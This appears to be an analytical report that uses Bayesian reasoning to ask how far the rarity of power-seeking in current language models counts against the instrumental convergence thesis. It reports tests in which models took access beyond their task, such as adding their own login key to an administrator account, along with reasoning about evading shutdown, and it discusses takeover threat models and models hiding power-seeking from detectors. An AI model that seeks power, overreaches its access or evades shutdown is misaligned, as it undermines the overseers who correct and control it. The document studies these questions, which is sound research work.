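# How much the absence of power-seeking in current AI systems counts against instrumental convergence

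## The thesis, the observation and four explanations for it

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means. Of these means, power concerns AI safety researchers most. The instrumental convergence thesis ("the thesis") is the claim that capable agents with widely different goals tend to seek power because it helps with most of those goals. Money is an everyday example of a means that serves many goals. Someone who hopes to open a bakery and someone who hopes to sail round the world would both be glad of more money, and a stranger could guess this without knowing either goal. Staying alive also helps with most goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

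### A weak version and a strong one

Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known statements, in 2008 and 2012. Bostrom defined it as the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, which implies that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the premise of this inference from its conclusion. He calls the premise Goal Realization. It is a claim about goals, and for power it amounts to the weak version of the thesis, that power is useful for most goals. He calls the conclusion Goal Pursuit. It is a claim about what agents will do, and for AI it amounts to the strong version, that capable AI systems will in fact seek power if developers build them in the ordinary way.

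The weak version can be true even if the strong one is false, because an agent with a reason to pursue something useful can have stronger reasons not to. Thorstad grants that money would help with many of his goals, but says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

The argument that AI could bring about a catastrophe needs more than the claim that power is useful. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, people will soon be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so; agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy; some of those misaligned agents will seek power over humans; and this will grow until humanity permanently loses control. The argument needs the strong version because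 the step from wrong goals to seeking power is a claim about what agents will do. Thorstad thinks it also needs a stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. If a system took over a spare server to finish a job early, that would be some evidence for the strong version but very little for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

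Mathematics has not closed the gap between the versions. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about agents in simplified environments, where each state carries a reward. If one action leads to more options than another, then for any initial assignment of rewards, at least as many ways of reshuffling them among the states favour that action as favour the other. Shutdown is a state with no exits, so most reshufflings favour avoiding it. Thorstad objects that we learn little about any actual agent by counting reshufflings. A man who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her did not end up that way by luck, even though one swap of his values would have made him a robber. In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad added that the theorems leave out the designers, whose choices we would need to know about.

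Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He considers an agent that always picks the option with the best expected result by its own standards, and he draws those standards at random to represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals. On his definition, a position gives the agent more power if it lets the agent choose from a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence: a random agent may be at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, strictly more likely to choose it, or certain to choose it. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is strictly more likely to choose it. If its range of options extends beyond the other's in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

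That vindicates the weak version, within an idealised model. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes from three up. Suppose there are four, and the agent must choose between two paths. On the veto path, it may rule out one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. On the boost path, it may raise the probability of one outcome to one half, which leaves one sixth for each of the others. An agent that is content with anything except a single disaster should take the veto path, because it can rule the disaster out, while the boost path leaves a one-in-six chance of it. An agent that cares about only one outcome should take the boost path, which gives it a chance of one half instead of one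 third. Without some knowledge of the agent's goals, we can't say which path confers more power, so we can't predict which one it will choose.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The ability to bring about almost any outcome at will is attractive to an agent with nearly any goals, unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt has very serious downsides. He thinks the thesis may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in a world with many agents, where none can hope for that much power.

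### The observation

Power-seeking here means acquiring resources, access or freedom from oversight beyond what the assigned task needs, which is close to the definition in *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026). Current language models seldom do this unprompted. This report calls that observation "the absence", although the behaviour is rare rather than totally absent. *SysAdmin* reports a rate between 0 and about 5 percent, depending on the model. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which counted a somewhat wider class of forbidden shortcuts, calls the behaviour "uncommon overall, but not absent".

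### Four explanations

At least four blocking conditions would each make power-seeking rare even if the thesis were true. A blocking condition is one that would, by itself, keep a system from seeking power.

The simplest explanation is a lack of capability. A system that cannot work out that extra access would help, or cannot obtain it, will not seek it, whatever its goals. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 partly supports this. According to the summary in AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control, though they are improving in the relevant areas. But power-seeking can require much less capability than that. One warning sign in the *SysAdmin* tests is a model adding its own login key to the administrator's account while configuring remote access, which takes a line or two of code. When Azarm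 and colleagues told models to seek power, their detector caught it every time, so the models were capable of it. Low capability therefore explains the lack of large-scale power-seeking better than the lack of small-scale power-seeking, unless the models lack the ability to notice, without a hint, that the key might be useful.

A short planning horizon would also be enough to explain the absence of power-seeking, because gaining power usually takes effort now and brings benefits later. If administrator rights take an agent ten minutes to get and save it one minute on every later task, getting them leaves the agent seven minutes behind after three tasks but ninety minutes ahead after a hundred. An agent that looks only three tasks ahead has no reason to get them. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) offers some evidence that language-model agents are short-sighted in this way. It reports that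 agents that reason step by step choose what scores best locally and commit early to moves they cannot undo, and that better reasoning at each step does not fix this. The planning horizon overlaps with capability. A law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, lists executing long-term plans among the abilities that a loss of control would require. The horizon can also change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a long-running model that the company's earlier tests had missed and that led it to pause internal access. OpenAI's explanation is that persistence gives a model more opportunities for unwanted actions. Persistence is different from planning further ahead, though the two probably go together.

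Training is another possible explanation. Developers reward models for following instructions and keeping within bounds, which could suppress power-seeking in a system that would otherwise show it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the same 76 tasks at 16 points in its training, and the results varied widely by stage. The share of answers containing reasoning of the kind the thesis predicts, such as ways to evade shutdown, rose from 25.0 percent to 46.1 percent, then fell to 11.8 percent in the released version. The paper advises caution about the absolute figures because its two AI judges agreed on only 55 percent of answers at the peak. The fall is also poor evidence of deliberate suppression, because it came during a stage that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics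 and code. And because the tests measured only what the model wrote, they might not distinguish a tendency that training removed from one that it hid.

The last explanation is that power does not serve the goals these systems have, or serves them too little to matter. A goal such as answering one question within the rules of one conversation ends once the answer is given. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the idea that an AI's goals may be tied to a context and compete with other tendencies, and replies that a system able to plan should still recognise the value of power. The paper argues that even a system that ran on learned habits might acquire power-seeking ones, since training selects habits for their usefulness. Thorstad would answer that a system able to plan can still have competing aims. He asked GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of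 curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. A model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what it would do if it had the means to act, but the example shows how a second aim could block the obvious route to the first. Tarsney allows for agents that are simply averse to seeking power, and says that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should think aversion no more likely than attraction. That may not apply to models that companies have trained for obedience, since we know something about their goals.

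As explanations, training and goals are compatible with the strong version only if their effects are temporary. The strong version is a claim about systems that developers build in the ordinary way, so it is false if ordinary training keeps suppressing power-seeking as systems become more capable, or keeps producing goals that power does not help achieve. Low capability is compatible with the strong version, which concerns capable systems, and much the same is true of a short horizon.

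### Overdetermination

All four conditions can hold at once. The same model can be a poor long-range planner, have no means of acquiring much, have been trained for months to obey, and have no aim that outlasts the conversation. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when several conditions are each sufficient for it. Bernstein's *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell Us About Overdetermination* uses the standard example, in which Billy and Suzy each throw a rock at a window. The rocks hit at the same time and the window shatters, but either throw would have been enough. Similarly, a developer who dropped all training against power-seeking from a model that could not plan past its current task might see no difference, and might wrongly conclude that the training had never mattered.

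Bernstein notes, however, that with one rock the window would have shattered with slightly less force, so one can argue that the two throws jointly caused the actual shattering. The word "sufficient" is also imprecise for AI systems. Each condition has to account for a rate of a few percent at most, and removing one might change that rate a little even while the others hold.

### Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

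A broken window does not reveal who threw, and the rarity of power-seeking does not reveal what produced it. It may still be evidence about the thesis, and Bayes' rule gives the way to measure how much. Call a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, their credence. The prior is the credence before a piece of evidence comes in and the posterior is the credence after it. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the credence that the claim is true divided by the credence that it is false:

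posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio below 1 lowers credence in the claim, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a caller thinks a neighbour is as likely to be home as not, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. At eight on a winter evening, he finds all her windows dark. They are always dark when she is out, but at that hour they are dark only one time in five when she is home. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2, the posterior odds are 1 to 5, and his credence that she is home drops from 50 percent to about 17. If he came at three in the morning instead, when people are asleep, her windows would be dark 95 percent of the time even if she were home. The likelihood ratio would be 0.95, and his credence would drop from 50 percent to about 49.

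The windows are just as dark on both visits, but the visits differ in how probable darkness was if she was at home. Likewise, the rarity of power-seeking is strong evidence against the thesis if a true thesis would by now have led to plenty of power-seeking among language models, but much weaker evidence if any one of four blocking conditions would have kept the behaviour rare anyway. How far should the absence lower credence in the thesis, given that all four explanations can be true together and that people can easily count the same reassurance twice?

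## How much a single absence can show

A small probability model gives a first answer. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates. In the model, "the thesis" means the strong version, since the weak version is not about behaviour.

### The base model

A system seeks power if and only if the thesis is true and no blocking condition holds. The four blocking conditions, one for each explanation, are low capability, a short planning horizon, training, and goals that power does not serve. Each holds independently with probability 0.5. The prior credence in the thesis is 0.6.

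If the thesis is true, power-seeking appears only when all four conditions fail, which is as likely as four coins all landing tails. That probability is 0.5^4, or 0.0625. The probability of the absence is the remainder:

P(absence | thesis) = 1 − 0.5^4 = 0.9375

The vertical bar means "given". If the thesis is false, the absence is certain, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9375 ÷ 1 = 0.9375. The prior odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and the posterior odds are 1.5 × 0.9375, or about 1.41. The absence therefore lowers credence in the thesis from 0.60 to 0.584, a drop of less than two percentage points.

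If there were only one blocking condition, the same observation would count far more against the thesis. The probability of seeing no power-seeking if the thesis were true would be 0.5, and credence in the thesis would drop from 0.60 to 0.429, so someone who had thought it probably true should now think it probably false.

| Number of conditions, each with probability 0.5 | Probability of the absence if the thesis is true | Credence in the thesis afterwards |
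|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.429 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.529 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.568 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.584 |

A long list of explanations does not protect the thesis much if each one is improbable. If four independent explanations each have a probability of 0.2, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 0.59, and credence in the thesis falls to about 0.47. So people who agree on the four explanations can still disagree about whether the absence matters, because they may assign them different probabilities.

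Credence in the thesis falls only slightly in the base model because the absence was so likely to begin with. Before looking, someone who accepts the model assigns a probability of 0.6 × 0.0625 = 0.0375 to seeing power-seeking, which would raise her credence to 1, and 0.9625 to not seeing it, which would lower her credence to 0.584. Weighted by their probabilities, these two credences average exactly 0.6, her starting credence. They must, because if she could predict which way the evidence would move her credence on average, she should already have moved it.

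In this model, a thousand runs of the same system without power-seeking lower credence in instrumental convergence only as much as one such run does, because the same conditions hold on every run.

### Fossils and the chance of detection

Taken literally, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" would rule out even that small fall. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces it to geologists of the 1890s who disagreed about how glaciers had carried rocks far from where they formed. In 1895 Thomas Sheppard credited the slogan to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself treated absence of evidence as evidence of absence. On a rival theory, the land had once been under the sea and melting ice had drifted across it. Bell replied that the sea would have left traces all over the country, and that where one kind was missing, others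 would have turned up. Hardly any had, so he concluded that the sea had not been there.

Bell's argument was reasonable because he had good grounds to expect traces. The philosopher Elliott Sober used probabilities to show why this matters in 2009, and Brewer credits him with the first full treatment of the question. His main example is a search for fossils. Two living species may share an ancestor or have separate ancestries, and an expedition digs for fossils of a form intermediate between them. If evolution is gradual, common ancestry guarantees that intermediates once lived. Under separate ancestry, they lived with probability q, which is less than 1. If intermediates lived, the expedition finds a fossil of one with probability a, the detection probability. If none lived, it finds nothing.

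The chance of a find is therefore a under common ancestry and qa under separate ancestry. Dividing one by the other gives 1/q, so a find favours common ancestry by the same amount however good or bad the search was. When the expedition comes home with nothing, the detection probability no longer cancels. The likelihood ratio in favour of separate ancestry is then

(1 − qa) ÷ (1 − a)

If q is one ninth, a find favours common ancestry by a ratio of 9, and a search that finds nothing favours separate ancestry by the amounts below.

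| Detection probability a | Ratio for a find (favours common ancestry) | Ratio for no find (favours separate ancestry) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1.89 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 |

Fossils are rare and expeditions cover little ground, so the top row is the realistic one. A find would be good evidence and a failure to find is almost none. As the detection probability rises, the two outcomes approach equal strength, and in the last row they reach it. (The calculation assumes that an intermediate form is equally easy to find on either hypothesis. This is a simplification, since common ancestry may imply that more such animals lived.)

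Even a poor search gives a ratio other than 1 for finding nothing, unless it had no chance of success. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, which replied to Sober's paper before that paper was published, calls this the "risk principle": an experiment that could confirm a hypothesis must also be able to disconfirm it. Anyone who would count an AI system's power grab as support for the thesis must also count its absence against the thesis, if only a little.

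The fossil formula needs one change before it fits AI. Common ancestry guaranteed intermediates, but a true thesis does not guarantee power-seeking in today's systems. Let p be the chance that a system seeks power if the thesis is true, and q the chance that it does so if the thesis is false, since power-seeking can also arise for other reasons. With a again as the detection probability, the likelihood ratio of the absence, with the thesis on top, is

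(1 − pa) ÷ (1 − qa)

The base model is the case where p is 0.0625, q is 0 and a is 1. The next table shows credence in the thesis after testers report no power-seeking, with q still at 0 and the prior still at 0.6.

| Chance of power-seeking if the thesis is true (p) | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 0.584 | 0.592 | 0.598 |
| 0.5 | 0.429 | 0.529 | 0.588 |
| 0.9 | 0.130 | 0.452 | 0.577 |

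The absence is strong evidence only towards the bottom left, where, if the thesis were true, the system would very probably have sought power and testers would very probably have noticed. Because the formula uses only the product of p and a, a low value of either makes the absence uninformative. For example, if a system has an even chance of seeking power and testers would notice one case in eight, the likelihood ratio is the same as for the base model.

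A sighting could shift credence much more than an absence, as with the fossils. If p is 0.0625 and q is 0.01, one clear case of power-seeking has a likelihood ratio of 6.25 and raises credence from 0.60 to about 0.90, while its absence has a ratio of about 0.95. The size of that increase depends heavily on q. If power-seeking were just as likely to arise when the thesis was false, a sighting would not be evidence either way.

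Brewer describes how the geologist Robert Stern tried to do something similar to estimating a detection probability. Certain rocks seem to form only where one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another, or where plates push ocean floor up onto land. Apart from a few disputed examples, the known rocks of this kind date only from the last billion years, so Stern infers that the present episode of plate tectonics began around then. Older traces might simply have eroded away, but he points out that other signs of plate movement survive from about 1.8 to 2 billion years ago. He argues that if evidence survived from before and after the gap between these periods, it should have survived from the gap as well. Brewer notes that this assumes destructive processes worked in much the same way throughout, when some event peculiar to the gap might have wiped out its traces.

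AI testers can do better because they can produce the behavior they are looking for, as Azarm and colleagues did when they told models to seek power. Their detector's perfect record suggests a detection probability close to 1 for open power-seeking within their test. Extending that result to other cases has the same weakness as Stern's inference, because a model that seeks power on its own account might have a reason to hide it, unlike a model following an instruction.

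### Sharing the blame for a failed prediction

If a lamp stays dark when someone flips the switch, the bulb may have burned out or the power may be off. The prediction that the lamp would light relied on two claims, that the bulb works and that the power is on, so its failure shows only that at least one of them is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. They use the term auxiliary hypotheses for the claims that a prediction relies on besides the one being tested. Similarly, the instrumental convergence thesis predicts power-seeking in a given system only when combined with the auxiliary hypothesis that no blocking condition holds.

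Bayes' rule gives a way to divide the blame. Write T for the thesis and N for the hypothesis that no blocking condition holds. In the base model, the absence is exactly the news that T and N are not both true. Since T and N are independent, the credence in each after that news is

new P(T) = P(T) × (1 − P(N)) ÷ (1 − P(T) × P(N))

new P(N) = P(N) × (1 − P(T)) ÷ (1 − P(T) × P(N))

With P(T) at 0.6 and P(N) at 0.0625, the first line gives 0.584, as before, and the second gives 0.026. The thesis keeps about 97 percent of its credence, while the hypothesis that nothing was blocking power-seeking keeps about 42 percent. The claim that was less credible to begin with loses the larger share of its credence. Similarly, someone in a village with daily power cuts whose light doesn't come on will suspect a power cut before a dead bulb.

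The obvious objection is that this division depends on N's initial credence. In *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), Strevens argues that the standard Bayesian solution to the Duhem–Quine problem begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution. He proposes another Bayesian solution, which he says also provides a basis for dealing with ad hoc auxiliary hypotheses, which people add to rescue a theory from a result it failed to predict.

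A defender of the thesis can always think of one more reason why models have not sought power yet, so ad hoc rescue is a real danger. Being honest about priors offers some protection. Suppose she had no blocking conditions in mind, saw no power-seeking, and then thought of a condition to which she would have given a probability of only 0.05 beforehand. Her credence in the thesis should still fall from 0.60 to about 0.07. To keep it near 0.60, she needs explanations that were already likely on other grounds. At least some of the four conditions have such support. Developers train models to keep within bounds, for example, and we knew that without looking at how often models seek power. It is much less clear how likely this training is to suppress power-seeking by itself.

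### Strevens's reply to Sober

According to Sober, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is an exaggeration, false but in many cases close enough to the truth to do no harm. Strevens suggests that statisticians who repeat it may mean that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. In his sense, evidence is objective to the extent that investigators can agree on the likelihoods that determine its strength.

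A failure to find a fossil does badly by this standard. To say how probable the failure was if the animal existed, we need to know how it lived and died, how often its remains turned to stone, and whether any of them ended up where the expedition dug. Strevens writes this as a sum over the possible auxiliary hypotheses:

P(e | h) = P(e | h and a1) × P(a1) + P(e | h and a2) × P(a2) + …

Here e is a piece of evidence, h is the hypothesis, and a1, a2 and so on are rival auxiliary hypotheses, one of which must be true. Scientists may give these rivals very different probabilities and so disagree about the sum. In the base model the sum has only two terms. The probability that some condition blocks power-seeking is 0.9375, and in that case the absence of power-seeking is certain. If no condition blocks it, the absence is impossible. The likelihood of the absence is therefore the credence that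 something is blocking power-seeking, and people disagree about that credence.

A find at least partly avoids the problem. If the animal never existed, nobody can dig up its fossil, so everyone will take a fossil as overwhelming evidence that it did exist, however likely they think fossilisation is. Common ancestry is harder to judge, because an intermediate form might have existed on either hypothesis. But the uncertain chances of fossilisation and discovery appear in both likelihoods and cancel, just as a did in the ratio for a find above. They don't cancel when the expedition finds nothing.

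Applied to AI, this is an objection to treating any single posterior as the right one. Starting from 0.60, a reader who gives each blocking condition a probability of 0.2 should end at about 0.47, while one who gives each 0.9 should end at 0.59998. Both agree that the absence counts against the thesis, but Strevens argues that agreeing on the direction of an update is worth little without agreeing on its size. After a fruitless search, we need to know whether the thing probably isn't there or whether we have hardly looked. Likewise, we need to know whether the thesis is false or whether the systems so far could not have revealed it.

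This seems right about the base model's second decimal place, but too strict as a general policy. Strevens says that objectivity comes in degrees, and people who can't agree on a number may agree on a range. Anyone who accepts the model's structure and gives each of four independent conditions a probability of at least 0.2 will agree that the absence should not lower credence from 0.60 to below about 0.47. Strevens also admits that his reading of the slogan has an extreme consequence, which is that no amount of fruitless searching would be scientific evidence against the claim that something exists, unless the search covered every place it could be. He says he is interpreting the slogan rather than defending it, and he allows that the view may "go a little too far".

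The thesis is also easier to test than a claim that a fossil lies somewhere in the ground, because it is about what capable systems tend to do. If a wide range of capable systems with long planning horizons did not seek power under good surveillance, its defenders could not reply that further searching might find a system that does.

Brewer thinks the argument over probabilities overlooks one use of an absence. Geologists treat missing rocks as evidence about the Earth's deep past even though such old rocks were never likely to survive, and Brewer defends the practice because it makes people examine their auxiliary hypotheses. Stern's claim gave his opponents a reason to investigate whether erosion, or a hotter Earth, had destroyed the missing rocks. This is a good reason to do research, but not to lower credence further than the likelihood ratio warrants, because a geologist can study erosion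 without first deciding that the rocks never formed.

The research could still change how much the absence counts against the thesis. If investigators showed that one of the four conditions in the base model did not hold, credence in the thesis would drop from 0.584 to 0.568. If they showed this for three, it would drop to 0.429. Developers can vary the conditions, as geologists cannot when they study erosion in the Mesoproterozoic, by giving a model a longer task or leaving out a stage of its training.

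### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the conditions are independent of one another, but capability and planning horizon plainly are not, and the next section drops this assumption. The model also assumes that each condition is independent of the thesis. Strevens similarly assumes, for simplicity, that hypotheses are independent of their auxiliaries, and calls this assumption "rather tendentious".

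Explaining the absence of power-seeking by training or goals is especially doubtful as a defence of the thesis, since a lasting effect of either would make the strong version false. A reader who puts a probability on "training explains it" therefore has to decide how much of that probability belongs to a temporary effect, and the behaviour of present models may not help much with that.

The base model also treats power-seeking as something a system either does or doesn't do, whereas testers have measured how often it happens. Suppose a system takes unneeded access in 2 runs out of 100. We would expect this if the thesis were true and training held the behaviour back 98 times in 100, or if the thesis were false and the system sometimes misjudged what its task required. In the base model, that result counts as an absence, and so as slight evidence against the thesis. A finer model would compare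 the probability of a 2 percent rate under each hypothesis. The comparison could favour either one, depending on how often blocking conditions fail and how often systems take access by mistake. The base model has no term for the first and sets the second to zero.

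## How the explanations interact

The four conditions in the base model are independent until someone observes that a system has not sought power. After that, evidence about one condition should change the observer's credence in the others and in the thesis.

*Probabilistic Inferences in Bayesian Networks* (2010) illustrates the pattern with a pavement that rain or a sprinkler could have wet. If we learn that it rained, we should become less confident that the sprinkler was on, and if we learn that it didn't rain, we should become more confident. The first inference is an example of explaining away, in which support for one explanation of some evidence falls when another explanation turns out to hold. If we had never seen the pavement, knowing whether it had rained would not have helped us guess whether the sprinkler was on. As *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*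 (2026) explains, conditioning on a common effect creates a correlation between its causes.

### Finding that a condition holds

In the base model, the absence of power-seeking has five possible explanations: the thesis is false, or one of the four conditions holds. Observing the absence raises credence that the thesis is false from 0.40 to 0.416, and credence in each condition from 0.50 to 0.519.

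Suppose an investigator then establishes that the system cannot plan far enough ahead to benefit from power. That alone would prevent power-seeking, so the absence was certain whether or not the thesis is true, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Because the short planning horizon fully explains the absence, her credence in the thesis returns to 0.60 and her credence in each of the other three conditions returns to 0.50.

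Credence returns fully to 0.60 only because each condition is sufficient by itself. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) describes the opposite case, in which flammable material and a source of ignition together start a fire. Someone who sees smoke and then finds the material should become more confident that there was a source of ignition, because the material could not have burned without one.

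Two blocking conditions, such as mild training and a fairly short horizon, might each be too weak to prevent power-seeking alone but strong enough together. If these were the only two conditions, and they were independent with probability 0.5 each, the absence of power-seeking would have a probability of 0.25 if the thesis were true, and observing it would lower credence in the thesis from 0.60 to 0.273. Finding that the training was in place would then raise credence in the thesis only to 0.429, and credence in the short horizon from 0.636 to 0.714. So anyone who defends the thesis by citing training has to show that the training was enough to prevent power-seeking, not just that it took place.

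### Ruling conditions out

If investigators find that a condition does not hold, the absence of power-seeking has one fewer explanation and so counts more against the thesis. The table shows this effect in the base model as investigators rule out one condition after another in a system that still does not seek power.

| Conditions ruled out | Credence in the thesis | Credence in each remaining condition |
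|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.584 | 0.519 |
| 1 | 0.568 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 0.529 | 0.588 |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.714 |
| 4 | 0 | none remain |

Removing the first explanation lowers the probability of the thesis by less than two percentage points, and removing the last lowers it by nearly 43. Each removal doubles the probability that a true thesis would have led to power-seeking, from 0.0625 to 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and finally 1. If the thesis is true, the probability of seeing no power-seeking therefore falls only from 0.9375 to 0.875 with the first removal, but from 0.5 to 0 with the last.

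The final credence of zero depends on the model's assumption that nothing else could block power-seeking. If there were a 10 percent chance of a fifth condition that nobody had thought of, ruling out the four known ones would leave credence at 0.13.

Investigators also have to remove the conditions together, just as someone would have to stop both Billy's throw and Suzy's to save the window. Suppose they run four experiments on one system, removing a different condition each time and restoring it afterwards, and never see power-seeking. If the thesis is true, at least two conditions must have held to begin with, because a single one could not have prevented power-seeking in the experiment that removed it. The probability that at least two of the four hold is 11/16, so credence in the thesis falls to 0.508. If they had removed all four at once and still seen no power-seeking, it would have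 fallen to 0.

### Compatible explanations that compete

Philosophers of science often model competing hypotheses as mutually exclusive, so that at most one can be true. Schupbach and Glass (2017), in *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity*, argue that this is an idealisation and often a poor one. They distinguish two ways hypotheses can compete even though both might be true. Competition is direct if one hypothesis makes the other less probable before we consider the evidence. For example, a detective may doubt that Smith and Jones carried out a robbery together because he knows they are enemies. Competition is indirect if accepting one hypothesis weakens the support that the evidence gives to the other. For example, wet grass is weaker evidence that the sprinkler was on once we accept that it rained.

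Their measure of competition between hypotheses H and H′, in light of evidence E, is the average degree to which each counts against the other once we have the evidence:

Comp = ½ × log [P(H | not-H′ and E) ÷ P(H | H′ and E)] + ½ × log [P(H′ | not-H and E) ÷ P(H′ | H and E)]

A positive value means that the hypotheses compete, a negative value that they support each other, and zero that neither bears on the other. The direct part is the same formula without E. The indirect part is the support E gives each hypothesis on its own, minus the support E gives it once we accept the other, again averaged over the two. Schupbach and Glass prove that the direct and indirect parts add up to the full value.

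Let H be the claim that the thesis is false and H′ the claim that training blocks power-seeking. In the base model, H and H′ are independent before the observation, so they compete only indirectly. The degree of competition, using natural logarithms, is only 0.07, because three other conditions might also explain the absence of power-seeking. It rises to 0.32 if investigators rule out two of those conditions, and to 0.80 if they rule out all three. Whether training is responsible therefore matters much more for the thesis once investigators have ruled out the other explanations.

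Schupbach and Glass's main scientific example is the extinction of the dinosaurs about 66 million years ago. At about that time, an asteroid or comet hit the Earth, leaving a crater at Chicxulub in Mexico, and there were massive volcanic eruptions in the Deccan region of India. Neither event excludes the other, but some scientists treat them as rival explanations and argue against volcanism on the grounds that the impact accounts for the relevant evidence without it. Others reply that the evidence is much more probable given both events than given the impact alone. If so, the two explanations may not compete at all. Renne and colleagues argued in 2015 that the impact had sped up the eruptions. If they are right, there may even be a direct link that makes each explanation more probable given the other.

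Asking for the primary cause of the extinction would make the explanations mutually exclusive, since only one cause can be primary. Schupbach and Glass think this changes the subject. The scientists originally hypothesized only that certain events took place, and those hypotheses can still undermine each other's support. People may similarly ask whether training or low capability is the "real" reason that AI models do not seek power, but any answer leaves open whether the other condition would have been enough on its own.

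Schupbach and Glass ran simulations with two hypotheses to measure how often assuming exclusivity leads to error. They generated ten million random probability models at each level of direct competition, on a scale from −1 to 1. For each model they built a second one that treated the hypotheses as exclusive, and checked whether the same hypothesis was most probable in both. The results matched more than 97 percent of the time when direct competition was above about 0.5, where each hypothesis is on average at least three times as likely if the other is false than if it is true. The match rate fell to about 70 percent near −1, where each hypothesis entails the other, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

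In a stricter test, the exclusive model had to identify every hypothesis with a probability above 0.5. Its accuracy was already below 75 percent when direct competition was 0.3, and fell to 35 percent near −1. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because the exclusive model can name only one hypothesis even when both are probable. The percentages also do not apply to blocking conditions. In the simulations, the evidence was always more probable if both hypotheses were true than if only one was, but when one condition is sufficient to prevent power-seeking, adding a second does not make its absence more certain.

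The mistake itself does carry over, and it can cause a large error in credence. Suppose a company learns that training is blocking power-seeking in one of its models. It then removes that training, changes nothing else, and still sees no power-seeking. An observer who thinks that only one of the four explanations can be true will have concluded from the first discovery that the other three were false. She will therefore believe that nothing is blocking power-seeking any more, and her credence in the thesis will fall to 0. In the base model, each of the other three conditions still had a probability of 0.5 after the first discovery, so credence should fall only to 0.568.

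It can also be reasonable to believe competing explanations together. Schupbach (2019), in *Conjunctive Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation*, imagines two burglars, Moriarty and Smith, who hate each other and would hardly ever work together. Moriarty leaves an M-shaped pendant at each crime scene, and Smith floods the house. If a victim comes home to a flooded house and finds the pendant, the detective should suspect both men, even though the guilt of either is a reason to doubt the guilt of the other. For a language model, a record of its training could similarly support one explanation, and a test of how far ahead it can plan could support another. The absence of power-seeking is less specific evidence because any of the explanations could account for it, just as any burglar might have taken the victim's missing valuables.

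### Henderson's objection

Henderson (2022) defends the older view in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses*, a chapter in Schupbach and Glass's edited collection *Conjunctive Explanations*. She argues that rival scientific hypotheses that look compatible are mutually exclusive when compared at the right level. She represents each hypothesis about the dinosaurs' extinction as a causal graph, with arrows running from causes to effects. The world cannot match both graphs, because in one only the impact has an arrow to the extinction, and in the other both the impact and another cause, such as volcanic activity, have one.

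Henderson denies that the first graph is just a special case of the second in which the volcanic arrow has zero strength. She argues that we should not identify a graph with the set of probability distributions it can generate. On her view, a graph with two arrows represents a world in which the second cause can operate, even if its contribution is negligible, and a graph with one arrow represents a world in which it cannot.

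We can test what this would change for AI by assuming that the thesis is true and comparing two graphs. In the first, only training can block power-seeking. In the second, training and low capability can each block it. We give the graphs equal credence, and each condition holds independently with probability 0.5. The absence of power-seeking then has a probability of 0.5 on the first graph and 0.75 on the second, so observing it raises our credence in the second graph from 0.50 to 0.60. If we then learn that training was blocking power-seeking, that credence returns to 0.50, because training would guarantee the absence on either graph.

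So explaining away still occurs after the change of level. The graphs are mutually exclusive, but the second one allows training and low capability to hold at once. Henderson may be right about what scientists compare, but it would still be a mistake to treat the four explanations as exclusive. The base model already assumes a single graph, with arrows from all four conditions, and leaves open which of them hold in a given system.

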